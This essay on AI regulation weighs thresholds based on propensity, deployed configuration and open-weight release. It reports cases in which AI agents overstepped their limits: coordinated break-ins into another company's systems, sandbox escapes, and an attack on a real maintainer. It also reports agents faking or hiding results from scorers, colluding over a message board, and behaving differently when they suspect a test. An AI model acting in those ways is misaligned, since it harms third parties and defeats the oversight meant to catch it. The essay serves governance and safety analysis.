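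The incident falls between rewarded and incidental behavior. The score gave agents a reason to cheat, but the instructions ruled out other approaches, and the task did not require entering another company's systems.

Agents that joined late may have taken requests and assignments from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If a rule counted such assignments as instructions, it could remove hundreds of the 700 from the count, and a large group of agents would look safer than a single one. A rule should probably treat an action as instructed only if a person with authority over the system asked for it.

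The incident also shows how much a rate depends on circumstances. The 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but over half of those that used the message board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

The report has several limitations. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 5% of the agents ran on that model. They also found altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all apparently small experiments by agents trying to hide cheating from the scorer, so more careful alterations might have escaped notice. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls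 in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

A larger gap is that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model. About 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended for production and has since withdrawn. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The report is therefore strong evidence that a group of agents can do this, but it doesn't give a rate that a certifier could use.

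A certifier who tests only the finished product would have missed the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the incident arose in development, long before the final version that outside testers usually see, and recommends giving some outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

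The calculation of M assumed that runs don't affect one another. At OpenAI, one agent's message drew in hundreds of other agents, so the events came in a cluster.

Rare behaviour is harder to find when it occurs in clusters. Suppose M's unauthorised steps came in groups of ten. The average would still be 5 events in 10,000 runs, but the chance of seeing any at all would fall from 99% to about 39%. A tester would need about 60,000 clean runs instead of 6,000. Even that figure assumes the tester lets agents interact as they would in use, because running them one at a time can't show behaviour they pick up from one another.

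Wijk and colleagues report that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents at OpenAI had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Later messages mostly shared information and ideas, mainly ways to cheat. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the group. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them made a breakthrough, and the share then rose rapidly to over 90%.

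Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so contact with other agents doesn't fully explain their behavior. But far fewer would probably have attacked Hugging Face without the login details and methods that other agents had posted. If customers will run M in teams, the certifier should measure its propensity in teams, including teams where one member has already misbehaved.

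### How much the circumstances matter

Anthropic's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how differently strong models can behave. Anthropic put the models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with some protections deliberately left out, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

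These figures aren't comparable with M's 1 in 2,000, because Anthropic's scenarios deliberately gave the model an opportunity. If 1 in 100 ordinary runs offered a similar opportunity, 3.1% would become about 1 in 3,200 runs, and 39% about 1 in 260. A certifier needs to know both how often the model acts on an opportunity and how often opportunities arise. The developer can measure the first before release, but usually only the operator knows the second.

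In the most serious run of AISI's own incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and it described the people it was targeting as simulated. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model to find out whether better information would have stopped it.

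The researchers went back to the point just before the attack and had the model's history condensed into a summary, as AISI's software does on any long task. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued its task on a simulated internet, so it could do no harm. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

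After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and it was clear for only three Claude models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, a certifier shouldn't estimate propensity by asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better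 to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training.

The models' written reasoning wasn't much help either. In runs where they attacked, models explicitly considered harm to real people only 11 to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

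The scaffold can also change a model's measured behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models' direct answers with their answers through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating them as equivalent to direct answers. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

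Much of the map-reduce effect may come from a change in question format. The scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question to the workers, so they answered an open-ended question. Switching between the two formats alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, partly because the study used different scoring methods for each.

Models also vary widely around the average. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A certifier therefore can't apply a standard correction for scaffolds and has to test the particular model and scaffold together. None of the four benchmarks involves an agent acting on its own, so this is only indirect evidence about unauthorised steps, but there is no obvious reason why those would be less sensitive to the setup than sycophancy is.

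### Models that suspect a test

A propensity test is meant to measure how a model acts in situations it treats as real. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the measured propensity will be too low.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of AISI's test cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, a judge model found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). The figure for earlier models was 32 to 36%.

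To see what this could do to a result, let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

The certifier wants r₀. If suspicion always prevented bad behaviour, r₁ would be zero, and r₀ could be calculated from the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox and the share of scenarios in which the model was suspicious. If that share was 43%, r₀ would be about 5.4%, still far better than Mythos 5's 39%. If it was 96%, r₀ would be about 78%, and the apparent improvement would not be real. The 43% and 96% come from other tests, and suspicion surely doesn't prevent every bad action, so neither result is an estimate of r₀. But a certifier can't choose between them without knowing how much suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint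 is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this.

A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better, but one that decides its surroundings are fake may behave worse. In the hacking incidents, models justified attacking their targets on the grounds that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust its results.

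They also note that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use, and therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. A clean result is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. A high measured rate of bad behaviour is therefore a good reason to restrict a model, but a low rate is a weak reason to clear it.

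### Should the threshold depend on spontaneity?

The case for a propensity threshold is strongest when the worry is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. A model that goes beyond what anyone asked of it could cause this even without a criminal or careless customer. A very capable model that never does so doesn't pose this risk.

A propensity threshold can also distinguish between models that a capability threshold can't. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are both very capable, but their rates in Anthropic's sandbox differed more than twelvefold. A propensity threshold also gives developers something to improve, because they may be able to get under it by training the same model to behave better, whereas the only way to get under a capability threshold is to sell a weaker model.

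A threshold based only on spontaneous action would miss misuse. A model that never takes an unauthorised step may still do whatever a criminal tells it to, and an obedient model could be more useful to a criminal than an erratic one. This rules out spontaneity as the only criterion, but it isn't a reason against using spontaneity to assess loss of control.

Operators could also game the criterion by giving broad instructions. If a company tells its agent to "use any means necessary", it can later describe almost anything the agent did as instructed. A rule could prevent this by counting an action as instructed only if the instruction clearly authorised it. Courts make similar judgments about employees, but regulators might have to make them about millions of agent runs.

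A more serious problem is that propensity varies with the task, the scaffold, the inference budget and the presence of other agents, and can change with further training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Capability also depends on the setup, but a certifier can at least look for the best result over a range of setups. For propensity, the certifier would have to find the worst rate over every situation the model might meet, and nobody has a good way to do that.

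Defenders of a propensity threshold can reply that the rule could list the circumstances that have caused trouble before, such as impossible tasks, long runs, teams of agents and badly isolated test environments, and set a limit for each, so the certifier needn't find the worst case. This would be better than a single average, and most of the list could have been written after the incidents of summer 2026, but the list would still miss whatever causes the next incident.

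Another difficulty is that developers would train on the list if it were published. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A regulator could keep some scenarios secret and change them often, as is common in other kinds of examination, but a model that recognises the general style of a test could game it without having seen the questions.

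All of these problems apply to any legal text that mentions propensity, however it is worded. For now, a measured rate is probably better used as a reason to add restrictions than as a reason to exempt a model from them.

### Learning from incidents

Because propensity tests are weak, METR (2026) put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations when it assessed the risk from AI companies' internal agents. It relied more on what agents had done, using incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It also considered the incentives companies' training methods gave models, the results of companies' red-teaming, experiments with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and cases where evidence of trouble was noticeably absent.

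The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead or review the work, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The investigation at OpenAI had neither kind of access to the main model. AISI's reruns of Mythos 5 show how useful it is to be able to run a model.

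METR's October 2026 approach to risk assessment also allows a company to redact non-public information from METR's report, but METR may disclose that the company has done so and whether any finding depends heavily on the missing material. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but evidence about alignment often comes from the same confidential training runs.

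These terms are better than letting a company quietly remove awkward findings, but a regulator would still have to rely on METR's judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't inspect.

Incidents also provide evidence only if someone notices them, and only after the harm, which is too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Reports of them rarely include the number of runs they came from. To estimate propensities from METR's 44 incidents, a regulator would need to know how many runs each company had made, how many of those offered a similar opportunity, and what instructions the agents had. Companies already hold most of this information, and requiring them to report it would create little work compared with the thousands of test runs that a certifier needs to measure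 even one rate.

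## Deployed configuration: what the system in use can do

Mythos 5 could reach real people during AISI's hacking test because AISI had connected it to the internet. Without that connection, the same model could have attempted the same attacks without harming anyone outside the test. A rule-writer might therefore want to restrict what a model is connected to, whatever its abilities or tendencies, and a threshold on deployed configuration does this.

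### What a configuration includes

A configuration has at least eight parts. The table sets them out for two imaginary products that both run M.

| Part | Document reader | Server-maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One question, one answer | A loop that runs until the job is done |
| Tools | Search within uploaded files | Command line, code editor, email |
| Permissions | Read only | Change files and restart servers without approval |
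| Inference budget | 20,000 tokens per question | 50 million tokens per job |
| Safeguards | Refusals and a filter on answers | Refusals and a block on deleting backups |
| Monitoring | Monthly check of sample answers | Automatic alerts to an engineer on weekdays |
| Users | Staff of one law firm | Anyone in the company who can file a request |
| Setting | Contracts that a lawyer will check | Servers that run a hospital's booking system |

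The weights are identical, but the first product is a question-answering tool and the second is an agent.

The same kind of mistake can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares a tool that writes administrative summaries for staff with an equally autonomous one that explains consent to trial participants. An error in the consent explanation could lead someone to join a trial they don't understand.

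Systems with the same tools can act with different degrees of independence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper describes five versions of an agent with the same model and tools, each asked to explain generative AI's effect on the US economy. In the first and least autonomous, the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports. In the fourth, the agent does the research and returns to the user only for passwords, sign-off or problems it can't solve. In the fifth, it delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off switch.

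A capability benchmark can't distinguish these five versions, yet most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on such benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates a system separately for what it can do and what it is permitted to do. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a person approves consequential repairs because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data. Another system reads field reports and helps engineers choose equipment. ExxonMobil lets it only give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down a well.

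### The argument for regulating systems in use

Supporters of a configuration threshold argue that model weights can cause harm only when somebody runs them in a system. Permissions, filters and human checks make that system safer, and in the supporters' view a company that pays for these safeguards should get credit for them. A rule on the model alone gives no such credit, and it places the same burden on a system that reads documents as on an agent that works on servers.

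The point about harm is true, but many running systems are never submitted for approval by any company. A thief who steals M's weights will also choose a configuration. The Hugging Face break-in came out of a capability test. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the evaluators wrongly believed that the models had no internet access, so a regulator who read the paperwork would have approved a configuration that didn't exist. A rule has to cover what the system can actually reach, and someone has to check that.

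Credit for safeguards should depend on how often they fail. Let R₁ be the expected harm from a product while its safeguards hold, R₀ the expected harm once they fail, and f the chance of failure. Then

expected harm = (1 − f) × R₁ + f × R₀.

Suppose R₀ is 100 times R₁. If the safeguards fail 1% of the time, the expected harm is about twice R₁, a fiftyfold reduction from R₀. If they fail 10% of the time, it is about eleven times R₁, only a ninefold reduction. A certifier who watches the product behave well learns R₁ but very little about f. Theft of the weights is especially bad because it permanently removes every safeguard around them at once.

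The worry about harmless uses has some support. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that applying one standard to very different agents creates either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. But the burden depends on the duty and on who bears it. If a capability threshold requires M's developer to guard the weights, the law firm that uses the document reader has nothing extra to do. The worry is therefore a good argument against banning M outright, but a weak one against requiring the company that holds M to secure it.

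### Settings that change in minutes

An engineer can turn the document reader into something like the server agent by adding tools and permissions, without changing the weights. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes how engineers who use coding agents already choose low autonomy for risky jobs and high autonomy for others. Zheng and colleagues consider it an advantage that ExxonMobil can switch its data-repair system between advising and acting without reassessing what it can do. The same flexibility means that a regulator's approval may describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

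Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals has a change like this built in. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system renews prescriptions by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The software may be the same before and after the change.

Human review can also become less careful while the settings stay the same. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can keep users from approving whatever an agent proposes. If the server agent sends one engineer 600 requests in an eight-hour day, the engineer has 48 seconds on average to review each one, even though the written configuration still requires a person to approve every change.

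Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to deal with this in a draft bill on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it, nor does review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. This is a better test than asking whether a human is "in the loop", though to apply it an inspector would need to know how long reviewers spend on each output and how often they reject one.

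The natural response is to lock the settings. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a table in which a security team records how much autonomy the AI has in each workflow, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. The team's tools can then enforce the table. ExxonMobil's data-repair system sets hard limits on how many times an agent can loop, makes tools act only with the requesting user's identity, and keeps logs that nobody can alter. An outsider could partly verify such limits by reading the code, an approach that *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) tried on a few applications. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, for stated specifications and a stated environment.

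Locking a setting works only if the person who wants to change it can't unlock it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent its customers from changing a setting, but it can still change the setting itself, so a regulator would need logs or inspections to find out whether it had.

Monitoring covers some of what locks miss. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that Utah's pilot agreement provides for real-time AI monitoring of the system's functions, monthly reports to the state's AI office, and benchmarks for the company to share with the medical board. This suits prescriptions, where errors come one at a time and a pharmacist may catch some of them. It would do much less about a model that copied its own weights to another server, because the alert could come after the copying had finished.

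### Internal use as a deployment

If "deployment" means sale to customers, a configuration threshold misses the weeks or months in which developers use their strongest systems internally. The effects of this internal use can be large. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

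Companies accept in principle that using AI to improve AI is risky. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose safety policies cover it.

A rule could define deployment as any run in which a system can affect something outside its test environment or people act on its output, whether or not anyone pays. The developer's research agents would then count as deployed from the first day. For systems that act before a clinician reviews, Utah's draft extends malpractice liability to the developer and to anyone else who could in practice set up, steer, limit or switch off the system. A similar clause for AI developers would make it hard for a company to argue that nobody had deployed its internal agent.

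Pure testing probably needs an exemption, because requiring a regulator's approval before any test would lead to fewer tests. Given how the summer's incidents happened, the exemption should apply only if someone has checked that the test is isolated.

Reporting duties matter more for internal use than for products, because internal use has no customers who could complain. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. A duty to report within a fixed number of days would have been a small burden, although a regulator can't easily tell when a company fails to report something that only the company saw.

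A harder question is whether limits on customers should also bind the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reduced Claude's effectiveness on certain requests about frontier AI development. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's view that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own organisation can't use it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, so this is a charge of inconsistency, but it also applies to configuration rules. If a configuration is too dangerous for a customer, the developer needs a specific reason why its own copy is safer, such as better monitoring or staff who know the model's faults.

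### Results with and without safeguards

A regulator can give credit for safeguards without depending on them entirely by asking for two test results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, proposes this approach. The company first tests a version of the model that refuses nothing. It then tests the version it plans to offer, with refusal training and filters, against people trying to get round them.

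The result without safeguards shows a regulator roughly what an attacker could do by stealing the weights, retraining the model not to refuse, or using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals). This determines how well the company must protect the weights. The result with safeguards is evidence of what people can get from the product through its normal interface, which determines whether the company can offer it to the public. Both results are lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise the first and new jailbreaks could raise the second.

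| | Safeguards hold up in testing | Safeguards give way in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find dangerous abilities | Restricted access may be safe; the company must secure the weights | No deployment until the safeguards improve |
| Testers find none | Probably low risk | Possibly safe now, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model |

The bottom right cell is the least obvious. A model that obeys dangerous requests may be harmless because it is bad at carrying them out. A company that tested only for ability would never find out that its safeguards don't work, and would then put the same safeguards on a stronger model.

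The grid's results depend heavily on where the cut-offs fall. Bowen and colleagues tried it on four models from 2024, which companies have since replaced, using questions about dangerous chemistry. Two models counted as dangerous when the cut-off was 60% accuracy, and none did when it was 80%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary, calls the cut-offs arbitrary and purely illustrative.

One objection is that a company needs to show only that its model can't do harm or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform planning for stronger models and for failures. They also think tight access controls can protect the version that refuses nothing, which is plausible for a company that already guards its ordinary weights well.

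Their proposal is mainly about misuse, and they say it doesn't address misalignment. For an autonomy threshold, the "safeguards" would also have to include the permissions, budgets and approvals that keep a system from acting. M's two results would then be a 20-hour time horizon without these limits and no ability to act inside the document reader. The developer would have to provide the security a 20-hour model needs, but could sell the document reader under ordinary product rules. A regulator could also demand better evidence that the safeguards work as the gap between the two results grows, because a wide gap means most of the safety comes from the product's limits.

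### A clinical scheme for tasks and actions

Some of the most detailed attempts to classify configurations come from medicine. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical AI. The table applies them to a patient with high blood pressure.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor past readings |
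| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which goes out once the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews the prescription itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the dose over months as readings come in |

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action together, within the workflow where they occur, so a product as a whole has no level. One system could show readings at A0 and renew prescriptions at A3 with the same weights.

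The level depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises it for the particular case. Two boundaries matter most. Between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare orders that are ready to run, so a careless click can do harm. Between A2 and A3, it starts to act without anyone approving the individual case. Utah's pilot crosses from A2 to A3 after 250 renewals, assuming the physician approves each of those 250 before it goes out.

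Others draw the important line in about the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician's approval from placing them, and argues that human oversight is most useful before an irreversible action. Utah's draft would let systems that act before meaningful review operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits.

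The scheme's levels describe a system's authority but not its competence. A poor model that renews prescriptions at A3 is more dangerous than an excellent one that suggests doses at A1. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) fills part of this gap for AI that moves equipment or patients. It requires evidence that a system is competent, then bases how much the system may do on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it and reverse or make up for it, and on how far the damage could spread. A hospital therefore wants proof that a system's capability is above some minimum, while a regulator worried about theft wants proof that it is below some maximum.

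It's too early to know how well the levels work in practice. Liu and Liu give examples of how to reason about a classification, but they say independent evaluators still need to test whether different people would assign the same level. The paperwork could also be heavy. A hospital with 40 AI tools and five task-action pairs for each would have 200 classifications to keep current.

### AI research set-ups

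The same approach is harder to apply to AI research, where the action is building the next model. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, has started a project on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code and uses the improved version to make further improvements. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell which configurations are recursive self-improvement rather than routine AI development, and which call for stronger safeguards.

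On its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expects recursive self-improvement to build up through models, tools, orchestration (the software that coordinates agents) and system design together. A test of the model alone would miss most of these, which is a good reason to assess the deployed configuration. IST also reports that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

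Turing Post draws a rough distinction between today's "self-improving" agents and recursive self-improvement. Most of these agents improve their own prompts, tools, memory and code. Recursive self-improvement would change how developers make models, including the data, architecture, training methods and evaluation of a stronger successor.

*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a 2026 column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, goes further and matches safeguards to five kinds of set-up.

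| Research set-up | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| AI optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| AI forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
| AI does most of the research process | Special licence, continuous audit |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top security and joint international evaluation for all experiments |

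The column argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals don't control the separate steps of the loop because they start from what a model can do and how catastrophic the harm could be. It recommends that different systems handle the steps, so that no single system proposes a change, makes it and judges the result. It would also require a person to approve every major change.

The same model could sit in the first row at a university and in the fourth at a company that has given it a training cluster, so the configuration clearly matters. But a company can reach the fourth row by connecting parts that each belong in the second. ExxonMobil's data-repair system is a small-scale example. Each of its sub-agents rates a level lower than the whole system, because only the combination can carry out a goal like "find and fix data gaps" from start to finish. A regulator would therefore have to classify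 the whole research loop, including the people in it, and companies would often dispute the result. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the work.

### What this means for tool-only proposals

A rule that allows only tool-like AI has to define a tool, and the clinical boundary between A2 and A3 is probably the best definition available. A tool may inform, advise and prepare, but a person must authorise each consequential action, under review conditions like those in Utah's draft. Without those conditions, an agent would count as a tool even if the person approving its actions was exhausted.

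A ban on everything above that line would leave capable weights in existence. M would be legal as a document reader, and its developer or a thief could turn it into the 20-hour agent by changing the software around it. The ban would also end Utah's pilot, which renews a prescription for $4, along with low-risk automation that few people worry about.

A ban on the capability would cover M's weights if the elicitation margin were wide enough. But it would also remove the document reader and every other product that runs a strong model under tight limits.

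Combining the two approaches looks better than using either alone. The configuration rule would determine what people may run, both inside and outside the developer, and the model's test result without safeguards would determine how securely the developer must hold the weights. This works only if the developer keeps the weights private, because a regulator can inspect the settings of a few dozen companies but not those of everyone who has downloaded them.

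## Why open-weight release points to the worst case

M's document reader is safe because the company that sells it keeps M on its own servers and allows M only to search uploaded files. If the company published M's weights, it could still sell the document reader, but it could not control how anyone else ran M. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so each user can deploy it in a different configuration.

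### What a download removes

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers lose control of a model's safeguards when they release its weights. Filters and monitoring run alongside the model as separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder.

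Safety training is currently easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that a few harmful examples are enough to undo it, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training by accident, so a propensity that a certifier measured before release may not hold for the copies people use.

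The effect of leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had, but a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. Casper and colleagues also doubt that filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. The ability to work independently for long periods is probably another example, since a model learns it from the same coding and tool use that make the model useful.

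Whoever has the weights can also add any scaffold, grant any permission and spend as much as they like on each task. Hardware sets some limit. Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection released in 2026, has 501 billion parameters according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so at one byte per parameter it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory just to load. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users who lack the skill to do it themselves.

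A developer can't take back open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

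In the formula for crediting safeguards, f is the chance that they fail, and publishing the weights sets f to 1 for anyone who wants them to fail. A regulator can still inspect a hospital that runs an open-weight model and require a person to approve the model's prescriptions. These measures cover operators who obey the law and are known to the regulator, but the threshold is mostly meant to address other operators.

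The method of bounding adversaries that Redwood Research describes also fails for open-weight releases, because no red team can represent everyone who may ever work on the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to estimate the worst case seems to be OpenAI's, made before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

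They began by describing their attacker, who has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Developers often omit this description. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that they should specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, because otherwise nobody can tell which attackers a result applies to.

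The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared these versions with three open-weight models from other companies and with OpenAI's o3, a strong closed model at the time. In both areas, OpenAI had rated o3 below High, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

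In biology, the fine-tuned model did much better than the version OpenAI released, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, the open-weight model in that comparison. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four points.

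OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The study by Wallace and colleagues was limited by fairly small data sets and simple scaffolds. They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Many of the hacking failures came from managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, which better scaffolds or training might fix. The result is a careful lower bound on what one well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025.

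For an autonomy threshold, the biggest gap is that the researchers deliberately didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, which OpenAI's framework also covers. The model was far from the High threshold, and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. This was reasonable in 2025, but it would be a much weaker argument for the best open-weight models of late 2026, which are far better agents.

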